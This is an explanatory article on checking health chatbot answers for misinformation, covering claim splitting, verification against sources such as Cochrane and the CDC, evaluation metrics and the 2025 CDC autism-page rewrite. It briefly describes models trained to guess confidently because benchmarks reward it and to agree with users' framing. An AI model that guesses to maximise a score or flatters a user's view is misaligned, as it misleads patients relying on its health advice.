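# Detecting misinformation in health chatbot answers: classifiers, checks against trusted databases, and their use in live conversation

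## What a misinformation checker for a health chatbot does

A health chatbot is a program that answers medical questions in ordinary language. Most are general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude; a few are products made only for patients or clinicians. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions. The editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites this figure with concern. The chatbots' answers read well and many are right, but some contain false, outdated or invented statements, which readers without medical training usually cannot identify. A misinformation checker ("the checker") is a second system that searches the chatbot's answer for statements that may be false, outdated or invented, compares them with sources its builders trust, and acts on those that fail the comparison.

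Take an invented exchange. A parent asks a chatbot whether the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, is safe for a one-year-old. The chatbot answers yes and makes four claims:

- C1: Large studies found no link between MMR and autism.
- C2: One dose gives full, lifelong protection.
- C3: You can give ibuprofen for a fever afterwards.
- C4: A trial of 40,000 children confirmed all this.

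C1 is true. C2 is false, because one dose leaves some children unprotected and vaccination schedules include a second. C3 is true only under certain conditions, such as when the dose suits the child's weight. C4 is fabricated, because the trial it describes doesn't exist. All four sentences have the same calm tone, so tone doesn't help sort them.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

A health chatbot runs on a large language model, which writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and adds one of them to the text. No step checks whether the text is true. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers adjust it until its probabilities match a huge body of text. Grammar and tone follow patterns that recur throughout that text, so the model learns them far more reliably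 than it learns isolated facts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this intuition into a bound. They start from a task that is easier than writing, namely sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can do this after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that rarely wrote falsehoods would therefore also be good at sorting, and where sorting is hopeless, writing must go wrong too. Roughly,

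error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting,

less two correction terms. One is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, the other when the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

Sorting true statements from false ones fails for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a newly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. In May 2025, the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. In medicine, the finding that MMR does not cause autism recurs across a vast literature, while the number of children in one trial may appear in a single paper. The bound predicts errors on sentences like C4.

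The bound also assumes error-free training text, which no developer has. Chatbots are trained on question-and-answer forums and social media as well as scientific text, as the BMJ Group noted in an April 2026 press release. The scientific text typically excludes paywalled papers, and only 30–50% of published studies are open access.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to score models encourage guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who try to maximise the score end up with a model that guesses. Human raters add to the problem because they tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *The System Hallucination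 Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists that preference among three explanations for hallucination, which means stating a falsehood confidently. Another is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Despite the proof, a model could avoid stating anything false by replying "I don't know" to every question, but it would be useless.

### Which false answers a claim-by-claim check can catch

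Misinformation checkers usually assess individual claims, which are statements that someone can judge true or false without the rest of the answer. This approach detects some kinds of failure much better than others.

Popular myths are the easiest to detect. Health authorities have rebutted the best-known ones by name, so a checker can find a source that directly contradicts the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Outdated guidance is harder to detect because it was once correct and old documents still support it, so the checker needs dated evidence. If the chatbot fabricates a trial or reference, as in C4, the checker can search for it, but finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding a source that contradicts the claim.

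A few words can turn a true claim into an overstatement. One dose of MMR protects most children, and C2 is false only because of the words "full" and "lifelong". A checker that drops those adjectives, or matches only the topic, will accept the claim.

A misinformation checker mostly misses false balance, which presents settled science and a fringe view as if they had equal standing. In "some people believe MMR causes autism, while others disagree", each half is literally true. An audit of five chatbots by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, published in *BMJ Open*, graded answers for this fault. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* quotes the audit's description of "hedging language that provided false balance".

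A claim checker misses harmful omissions entirely. For example, MMR contains live, weakened viruses, and doctors do not give it to children with severely weakened immune systems. If the chatbot leaves that out, there is no sentence to check, so the checker could correct all four claims without catching the omission. The patient cannot notice it either. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly describes a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction, with nothing in the text to show that something is missing. Catching omissions requires a separate tool that compares the answer with a list of what a good answer to that question must contain.

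In focus groups for *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked ten public health professionals and ten members of the public what was wrong with chatbot answers on vaccines, opioid addiction and partner violence. One professional objected to the advice to set boundaries with an abusive partner, which sounds sensible but can provoke worse violence. Others disliked the list format, because readers take the order of the items as a ranking. Zhou and colleagues conclude that fact-checking alone cannot deal with faults like omission and wrong priorities.

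### The MMR answer, step by step

The checker first does claim splitting, which turns the answer into separate claims, each with the conditions it needs. C1 to C3 need almost no change. In C4, "all this" means nothing on its own, so the checker has to rewrite C4 as a claim that a trial of 40,000 children confirmed the safety of MMR, and perhaps as further claims about protection and ibuprofen.

The checker next flags doubtful claims using a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to assign a label to a text. The classifier scores how suspicious each claim is, so that the slower steps can be reserved for the doubtful ones. Suppose it flags C1, C2 and C4. The flag on C1 is a false alarm, but an understandable one, since many sentences that mention MMR and autism together are false. C3 looks unremarkable and scores low, but a careful builder would still send any claim about medicines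 for a small child to the slower steps.

The checker then searches a collection of documents for passages that bear on each claim, a step called retrieval. The collection is part of the reference standard, the sources and rules used to decide which claims count as false. People dispute who should set this standard. For C1, the search returns reviews of large studies; for C2, a vaccination schedule with two doses; and for C3, dosing guidance with its exceptions. For C4, it returns real MMR trials, but not the one in the claim.

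A verifier then compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported, contradicted or unaddressed. C1 is supported and C2 is contradicted. C4 is unaddressed, because failing to find a trial does not prove that it never took place. C3 doesn't fit any of the three labels well, because the guidance supports only a narrower version of the claim.

Finally, the checker can leave C1 unchanged, tell the parent that a second dose is due, add the missing conditions to C3, and remove C4 unless the chatbot can provide a real reference.

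A chatbot system can also retrieve documents for the question before the model answers, and the model then writes its answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It should leave fewer false claims to catch, but it does not replace the checker, because the model can still misstate what the documents say.

### How often health answers are wrong

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts per field graded the answers. The experts judged 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The combined 49.6% is the figure that news reports repeat most. Newer models have since replaced all five versions tested, which Hedrih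 (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 (in Meta AI), ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2.

"Problematic" meant that an answer could plausibly steer a lay reader towards ineffective treatment or harm. The experts scored completeness and false balance as well as accuracy, so the 49.6% figure is not a count of false claims. The team wrote the 50 questions to push the models towards misinformation, and concedes that this may have inflated the result. Because the questions did not come from real traffic, the figure cannot be taken as the failure rate of ordinary answers, even for early 2025. Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, argued in ScienceAlert that the conditions nonetheless resemble real use, since most people use free versions and few word their questions with care. One of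 the questions supports his point about wording, as any worried parent might type "What are the risks of vaccinating my children?" Comparisons within the audit are more useful than the overall figure. Experts rated 32% of answers to open-ended questions highly problematic, against 7% for closed ones. Answers about vaccines and cancer did best, but about a quarter of them were still problematic.

In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) varied only the framing of the user's questions, testing 14 models between March and September 2025. They found that 14.4% of conversations were unsafe when the user's wording went against the evidence, compared with 5.1% when it agreed with the evidence. These figures depend on an unusual request at the end of each conversation, which asked for promotional text about the treatment's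 effectiveness or ineffectiveness. Such text featured in 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure.

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which analysed 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan between December 2022 and February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the replies for safety, and about one conversation in five fell in the high-risk band. The share was 8–12% for general health information, the category closest to the parent's question, and 33–48% for questions about symptoms and existing conditions. A high-risk score does not always mean the advice was false. In a close reading of 128 high-risk conversations, 61 contained incorrect or harmful advice and 56 lacked a referral to a professional. The participants were paid crowdworkers, so the rates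 do not represent their countries as a whole. The high-risk rate rose overall from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, though the study cannot fully separate the effect of the model from that of the period in which people used it.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter test to clinical advice, using 100 cases built from questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases for benefit and harm. The current version, with automated tests from May and June 2026, compares 20 language models and four clinical RAG tools. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The RAG tools had the lowest error rates.

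Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. This is partly due to the method, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and a parent's question does not call for a full management plan. Still, other studies found a similar pattern. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, and found more harm on average from omissions than from wrong advice in all six. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports 3.8% errors and 8.3% omissions for GPT-5.6-Luna, and 4.1% and 11.7% for Gemini 3.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception, with around 7% of each.

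Small studies of other recent models find few outright falsehoods, though some models produce more than others. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, 8 of 44 answers to questions about a wrist injury contained something inaccurate or misleading. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash produced four each, and ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity produced none. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*, none of 100 answers from GPT-5.5 and four rivals contradicted the guidelines, though Kimi and Gemini left out more key information than the others. Made-up references are still a problem. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports fabrication rates between 18% and 50% for the references ChatGPT-5.2 supplied. There is less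 evidence on the newest models. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first of 20 models, barely ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but it tests triage and does not count false claims.

Any of these counts may be too low because reviewers miss errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had annotators mark errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, then sent 834 passages, nearly all of them disputed, to medical experts. In about 70% of the comparisons, the expert marked an error that the first annotator had not. GPT-5, used as an extra reviewer, caught many of these errors but missed others that people had found.

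### Scoring a checker

Suppose a checker examines 100 claims, of which 10 are false.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false claims | 8 | 2 |
| 90 true claims | 9 | 81 |

Recall is the share of false claims that the checker flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 8 of 17, or 47%. The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that the checker wrongly flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. Even with a false-alarm rate of 10%, more than half the warnings here (9 of 17) are mistaken, and that share grows as false claims get rarer.

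F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It ranges from 0 to 1 and stays low if either is low. Here it is 0.59 for the label "false" and 0.94 for the label "true". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.76, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. A checker that flagged nothing would be right about 90 claims in 100, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.47.

These numbers all depend on the threshold, the suspicion score at which the checker flags a claim. AUC measures performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random false item above a random true one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose a detector gives the false claims C2 and C4 scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and gives C1 and C3 scores of 0.1 and 0.6. If C3 counts as true, there are four pairings of a false claim with a true one. The detector orders three correctly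 but scores C4 below C3, so its AUC is 0.75. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* reports AUCs from 0.49 to 0.66 for language models asked to tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones. At a threshold that gave 90% recall, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of the answers.

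## Choosing the health authorities to check against

Recall, precision and the false-alarm rate can be calculated only after someone has decided which claims are false. The builder of a checker largely makes that decision by choosing the sources in its reference standard. No single source is enough to judge all four claims in the MMR answer. C1 is about what research has found, C2 is partly about a vaccination schedule, C3 depends on the approved use of a medicine, and C4 depends on whether a trial exists.

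### What each source can settle

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes global guidelines and vaccine position papers. These suit a claim like C1, whose truth does not depend on the country. They are less useful for telling a parent when the second dose is due, because countries give it at different ages. England gives it at 18 months, while the United States has long given it at four to six years. To check a due date, the checker needs the national agency that publishes the schedule, such as the UK Health Security Agency or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

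The NHS website and MedlinePlus, a site for patients from the US National Library of Medicine, give medical advice in plain sentences that a verifier can compare fairly easily with a chatbot's. However, both sites leave out most of the evidence and many exceptions. Guidelines for clinicians include more of the exceptions. NICE writes guidelines for England that cover the treatment of most common diseases, but it does not set the childhood vaccine schedule. Specialist societies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) cover their own field in more detail.

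Cochrane, an international network of researchers, pools the studies on a question using a fixed method. Its 2021 review of the MMR vaccine found no evidence of a link with autism. It estimated protection against measles at 95% after one dose and 96% after two, and against mumps at 72% after one dose and 86% after two. The review supports C1 and contradicts the word "full" in C2.

For C4, the natural place to look is PubMed, the National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. Listing a paper there doesn't mean the library endorses it. For example, PubMed still lists the 1998 paper that started the MMR vaccine scare, marked as retracted.

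Official drug labels settle most of C3, since they give doses, minimum ages and the patients who should not take the medicine. The country still matters, because US labels for infant ibuprofen start at six months and NHS advice starts at three months. Labels are also easy to misread. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has claimed that the hepatitis B vaccine was studied only briefly. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a rebuttal from the group Voices for Vaccines, which says that the four or five days of monitoring in the package inserts cover short-term reactions such as soreness, and that the same inserts describe follow-up of nine to 18 months. A checker that retrieved only the passage on short-term monitoring would treat the false claim as supported.

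The practical terms differ as much as the content does.

| Source | Updates | Access by program | Licence | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Irregular; a position paper can stand for years | Downloads; its data interface serves statistics | Mostly free for non-commercial use | Local schedules and products |
| National agencies | Schedules about yearly, other pages at any time | Web pages, some feeds | CDC text mostly public domain; UK text under an open licence | Other countries' practice |
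| NHS website | Review about every three years, sooner if advice changes | Free interface after registration | Open, with credit to the NHS | Little cited evidence |
| MedlinePlus | Most working days | Free interface and bulk files | Own summaries public domain; outside publishers own the encyclopaedia and drug pages | Detail and exceptions |
| NICE | When new evidence warrants it | Interface for licence holders | Open terms within the UK; separate licence abroad | Vaccine schedules |
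| Specialist societies | Varies; AAP policy statements lapse after five years unless renewed | Mostly PDFs and web pages | Copyright, some paywalls | Anything outside the specialty |
| Cochrane | Review by review, often years apart | Interface for licence holders | Copyright; many reviews become free to read after a year | Questions with few studies |
| PubMed | Daily | Free interface | Free records; publishers own many abstracts | Full text; any judgement of quality |
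| US drug labels | Daily | Free interfaces (DailyMed, openFDA) | Mostly free to reuse | Unapproved uses; comparisons between drugs |

Most of the free sources with good interfaces come from the US federal government. The CDC, the drug regulator (the FDA) and the National Library of Medicine are all part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which Kennedy runs.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

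For three decades John Snyder, a paediatrician in Massachusetts, went to the CDC for current research and sent worried parents to its website. He recalls it as the most trusted source of its kind in the world (Brown, 2026, *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*). Someone building a misinformation checker would have had the same reasons to put the CDC first among the authorities to check against.

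On 19 November 2025 the CDC replaced its page on autism and vaccines. On the old page, the agency had reported "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism", according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. On the new page, it wrote that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", saying that studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It added that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. The CDC also removed scientific reviews of vaccines from the site.

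Andrew Nixon, the HHS communications director, called this a "common-sense update" that served transparency and "gold standard science". The page cites the Data Quality Act, a law on the accuracy of federal information, and alleges that agencies had made the old statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy. CDC officials gave a different account in CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, saying that political appointees at HHS had devised the text without the specialists who normally approve such changes. Kennedy later told The New York Times that he had personally ordered the change.

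Scientists replied that the evidence had already been gathered. Susan Kressly, the AAP's president, pointed to more than 40 high-quality studies from seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people. In FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, the vaccine scientist Paul Offit addressed the logic of the new wording, explaining that science cannot prove a negative.

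A study can limit how large an undetected effect could be. In a Danish cohort of 657,461 children, published in 2019, the autism rate among children who had the MMR vaccine was 0.93 times the rate among those who had not, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. The data therefore fit anything from a 15% lower rate to a 2% higher one, but not a large increase. Someone can always propose a harm confined to a group too small to move the average, and the CDC's page mentions "vulnerable subgroups". The Danish study had already found no increase in several subgroups, including children with an autistic sibling. A checker that rejected safety claims because harm was "not ruled out" would reject every statement that a medicine is safe.

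The page has changed since, though not on this point. The 2025 rewrite kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" but added an asterisk. The footnote said the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the Republican senator and physician whose vote had helped to confirm Kennedy. In July 2026, Cassidy agreed to support a nominee for CDC director after further edits to the page, according to *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026), but the page still called the heading's claim not evidence-based. In September 2026, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* still included both the heading and the statement that disputes it, but the footnote no longer mentioned the agreement and instead said that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism.

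### One claim, several verdicts

A checker retrieves passages rather than whole pages, so its verdict on C1, the claim about large studies and autism, can depend on which passage it retrieves from a page.

| Passage retrieved | Likely verdict on C1 |
|---|---|
| CDC page before 19 November 2025: studies show no link | Supported |
| Current page, key points: the claim is "not evidence-based" | Contradicted, or unaddressed on a close reading |
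| Current page, heading with asterisk | Supported |
| Current page, on MMR: official reviews found no association, with high strength of evidence | Supported |
| Current page, next paragraph: the MMR studies have serious flaws | Unaddressed |
| AAP statement: 40 studies, no link | Supported |

The CDC page in the second row is the most likely to mislead a verifier. Its key points refer to "infant vaccines", a term that further down the page means mainly those given in the first six months, such as the one against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The CDC discusses MMR separately, and there it concedes what C1 asserts before disputing the quality of the studies. A verifier that matches only the topic will miss the distinction and mark a true claim as contradicted. One that separates MMR from the other vaccines will do better on C1, but would still be likely to go wrong if the chatbot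 had written "MMR does not cause autism", because the CDC directly disputes that conclusion.

The choice of page within the agency matters too. Just after the change, Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) noted that other CDC and FDA pages still told readers there was no link. A researcher quoted in The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* considered most of the CDC's other autism pages accurate. This favours blocking individual pages rather than the whole agency. But the virologist Angela Rasmussen, quoted by KFF Health News, warned of the revised page: "It will be cited as evidence, even though it's completely invented." Other documents will repeat the page's statement, so a checker that blocks only that page may still retrieve the same statement from them.

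### A chatbot restricted to official sources

The US government has since tried using only its own sources as the reference standard. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that promises "simple answers only from official government sources". It runs with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to Legum (2026) in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*. Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other health topics. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) reported a mix of right and wrong answers and observed that the health answers cite agencies Kennedy runs.

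Such a system can give a wrong answer because the model misstates its source or because the source itself is wrong. A checker that uses the same source can catch the first kind of error but not the second. A reply that repeated the CDC's autism page, for example, would pass a check against official documents but fail one against Cochrane. Any test of a chatbot like this therefore has to use a reference standard from outside the government, such as a physician's own judgement.

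America.gov's first two days also showed that a chatbot's answers depend on more than its sources. At launch the chatbot contradicted several of President Trump's false claims, including his claim about the 2020 election. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that it then stopped answering some political questions while still rebutting other claims. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that some users got answers where others got refusals. The historical record had not changed, so the likelier explanation is a change to the chatbot's settings. The same could happen with a health question, and a user would see no trace of it in the cited documents.

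### Two sets of vaccine advice

The autism page is about a factual question. In 2026, American authorities also disagreed about what parents should do, and a checker cannot simply look up which of them is right on that question.

In January the CDC changed the childhood vaccination schedule to resemble Denmark's. The AAP, the American Public Health Association (APHA) and other groups sued, arguing that Kennedy and HHS had broken the law on how agencies make decisions. In March a federal court issued a preliminary injunction (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026), and the government appealed. By June, Techdirt was reporting an attempt to adopt the Danish model by executive order. On 10 August Trump signed an order that, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*, recommends fewer vaccines for most children and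 asks parents and doctors to space out the rest. The order does not mention autism, but Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in diagnoses. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, found that the order puzzled leading medical groups.

Many paediatricians told Brown that they could no longer direct families to the CDC, and some had begun to write their own guidance without waiting for the courts. *Under RFK Jr, CDC Turns Against Scientific Consensus On Autism And Vaccines* (Simmons, 2025) mentions the Vaccine Integrity Project, which scientists had already formed in April 2025. A chatbot builder might use it as a substitute authority.

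"The official US schedule" could mean different documents in February, April and September, which is a problem for a checker. The verdict on C2 doesn't change, because Denmark also gives two doses of MMR, so one dose is not the full course under either model. The verdict on a claim about the hepatitis B or rotavirus vaccine would depend on which schedule the checker used.

### Rules for conflicting authorities

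The most obvious remedy is to rank sources by type of evidence, but the ranking has to depend on the claim. A systematic review would outrank a single cohort study, which would outrank an agency's unsupported statement. Under this rule, the CDC's rewrite changes nothing for C1, because it reports no new study that could displace the reviews. But Cochrane reviews don't show which month a clinic will call a parent, and for a dose of ibuprofen the label is a better source than a review of fever treatments. A strict ranking also favours old documents, because reviews take years to produce.

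Another approach is to require several bodies to agree. Suppose three authorities each get a given claim wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong together is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7%. If all three copy the same document or answer to the same minister, the chance stays at 5%. So the CDC, the FDA and MedlinePlus should share one vote between them, while WHO, the NHS and the AAP can have one each. Even those three read the same studies, so the real gain is smaller than the formula suggests. The rule is also slow. When one body spots a new danger first, the checker will side with the bodies that have not caught up.

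A checker should use the health authority of the user's country for schedules, licensed products and phone numbers, but not for C1. MMR has the same effect on children in Boston and Leeds, yet a checker that used the American agency's page for every American user would return different verdicts in the two cities.

If the checker stores a dated copy of each version of a page and compares it with the last, it can detect the rewrite of 19 November at its next visit and hold the new text until a person has read it. The copies also let the builder explain why C1 was supported on one day and flagged the next. However, they cannot show which version is correct. Most changes to health pages are ordinary improvements, so a checker that kept relying on old copies would preserve outdated advice.

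The last option is to show the disagreement to the user. For the schedule this is honest, because the parent has to deal with a clinic, a school and perhaps an insurer that follow different documents. For C1 it risks the false balance that Tiller's audit of chatbots marked down, because it would present 40 studies and a rewritten web page as equals. A better message would give the finding first, then mention that the CDC now disputes it on its web page and that the rewrite is not based on any new study.

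These remedies work best in combination, and which one comes first depends on the kind of claim. For claims about the body or the research, the checker starts with the ranked evidence, then looks at whether independent bodies agree. For claims about what an authority recommends, it consults that authority in the user's country and includes the date of the recommendation. None of the published tests described here has compared such rules on the same claims, so the only support for this order is argument and the CDC episode.

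### Whether a developer may overrule an official agency

Under those rules, a private company will sometimes mark an official health agency's statement as false. One argument for allowing this is that a developer cannot stay neutral, because deferring to the CDC on C1 means overruling WHO, the AAP and Cochrane. Deference also assumes that the agency's own experts stand behind the text, but Debra Houry, the CDC's chief medical officer until August 2025, told CIDRAP News that scientists were not involved in the decision.

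A developer also cannot count on an official correction. Four days after the rewrite, Larson (2025), a scientist with a doctorate in pharmacology and toxicology, formally asked for the page to be corrected and taken down. Such requests can take about 17 months, which is too long for a parent with a one-year-old to wait. On 16 April 2026, the CDC (2026) answered two requests that a Professor Bar-Yam had sent about other guidance in October and November 2024. The agency blamed administrative changes for the delay and said the requests no longer applied because the guidance had since changed.

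The main objection to letting developers overrule a health agency is that they are less accountable than the agency. Voters can remove a government, and courts can suspend its decisions, as one did with the schedule in March. Users don't elect a chatbot's developer, and few would know that a filter had overruled an agency. A company allowed to reject the CDC's position on autism could also reject a drug regulator's warning because it hurts a business partner, or give in to a government that wants a particular answer. Developers can also be wrong. Agencies see outbreak reports and safety data before they are published, so a rule that requires published studies would sometimes dismiss a correct early warning.

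Another practical objection to blocking an entire agency is that it discards accurate material. Even the disputed page correctly reports that official reviews found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. That finding reflects how few studies have tested for the link and is not evidence of harm, but a checker should get it right.

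The objections are much weaker against a narrow power to overrule health agencies than against silent or general overruling. Under a narrow power, the developer would reject a specific factual statement only when several independent bodies and the underlying studies agree against it, and would publish the decision with its date and reasons. As an exception, the checker should pass on an agency's new safety alert, labeled as new, even when no other body has confirmed it. The developer should never overrule an agency's account of its own recommendations. If a parent asks what the CDC advises, the chatbot should state the CDC's advice, however poor the developer thinks it is, with the AAP's advice beside it.

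## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

Once a builder has chosen the sources, a chatbot's answer has to be split into individual claims before the checker can compare it with them. A six-sentence reply may mix true, false and uncheckable statements, which the checker has to assess one at a time. The later steps use only the list of claims that splitting produces, so they can't recover anything it leaves out.

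In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often errors are lost when an answer is split into claims. They planted one medical error in each of 380 answers from OpenAI's o3, leaving out errors of omission, and ran a simple checker on the results. The splitter turned the planted error into a claim in 88.7% of cases, and the checker flagged 87.5% of those claims, so about 78% of the errors were caught. Roughly half of the missed errors were lost during splitting.

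### From sentences to claims

Take a slightly fuller version of the running exchange. A parent mentions that her daughter is one and asks whether the MMR vaccine is safe for her. The chatbot replies:

> Yes, and it's natural to worry. Large studies found no link between it and autism. One dose gives full, lifelong protection. You can give her ibuprofen for a fever afterwards, as long as she isn't dehydrated and you follow the dose for her weight. A trial of 40,000 children confirmed all this. Do call your doctor if you're unsure.

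The splitter, usually a language model with written instructions, first separates the sentences. It then drops whatever cannot be true or false, which in this answer is the reassurance and the suggestion to call a doctor. The "yes" does make a claim, though it looks like filler. As an answer to the parent's question, it means that MMR is safe for a one-year-old, which the other claims support.

Advice often contains an implied claim. In their list of medical error types, Farrow and colleagues illustrate a dosage error with an instruction to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache. This is twice the usual maximum single dose for an adult, and a splitter that discards every instruction would miss the error. The splitter should instead extract the implied claim that 2,000 mg is a suitable dose. Other statements, such as "your daughter has a mild fever", are true or false but can't be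 checked against a health database. The prompt that Farrow and colleagues used therefore separates claims about medicine from claims about the patient.

Next the splitter extracts the claims, dividing any sentence that makes several, and replaces vague references with what they refer to. "It" becomes "the MMR vaccine", "her" becomes "a one-year-old", and "all this" has to be spelled out. The missing detail may be several messages back. If the parent had mentioned a kidney problem at the start of the conversation, the claim about ibuprofen would have to include it, since ibuprofen can harm weak kidneys.

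The order of these steps can vary. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tells the model to decide whether a sentence contains anything verifiable, restore its context, and work out how its parts relate before dividing it. The model can also stop early and report that the sentence contains no verifiable claim, or that there is too little information to restore the context, which is better than guessing what a word like "it" refers to.

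Each claim must keep the conditions stated in the answer. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a checker for biomedical RAG answers, explicitly requires any "not", "may" or "if" in the answer to reappear in the claim, so that "the drug works when taken with food" doesn't become "the drug works". Conditions about age, dose and pregnancy matter most. For example, the claim that a woman can have the MMR vaccine must keep the condition "if she is not pregnant", because the vaccine is live and should not be given during pregnancy.

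### FActScore and its assumptions

Most current splitters follow a pattern that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set for scoring long answers. They found the sentence too large a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Their unit is the atomic fact, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. The score of an answer is

supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts,

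and a model's score is the average over the questions it doesn't decline.

The team asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT split each biography into individual facts, human annotators corrected the splits, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Newer models have since replaced these early-2023 versions. All three systems made more errors near the end of a biography than near the start, so a checker that read only the opening sentences to save money would skip the least reliable part.

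Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but health answers don't. For example, the CDC's autism page contradicts itself, and people can argue about which claims it supports.

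Weighting all claims equally can make the score misleading even when the sources are perfect. If C3 counts as supported, the MMR answer scores 2 out of 4. Adding four harmless true claims, such as that a virus causes measles, raises the score to 6 out of 8, though the parent still believes that one dose is enough. The formula also does not account for anything the answer leaves out. A checker can avoid the weighting problem by using the list of claims instead of the average.

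### MedScore's adaptation to medical answers

A sentence from a biography usually makes sense alone. Medical answers are full of "if", "in your case" and "it might be", and splitters designed for biographies handle them badly. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, sort the bad claims into three kinds:

- A hallucinated claim adds something the answer did not contain, such as that ibuprofen is the best treatment for a fever after MMR.
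- A context-dependent claim means nothing alone, such as "A trial confirmed all this".
- An incomplete claim has lost a condition. One of the paper's own examples involves a sentence that begins "If the tests are rare". Without that clause, a remark about rare tests becomes a remark about all tests.

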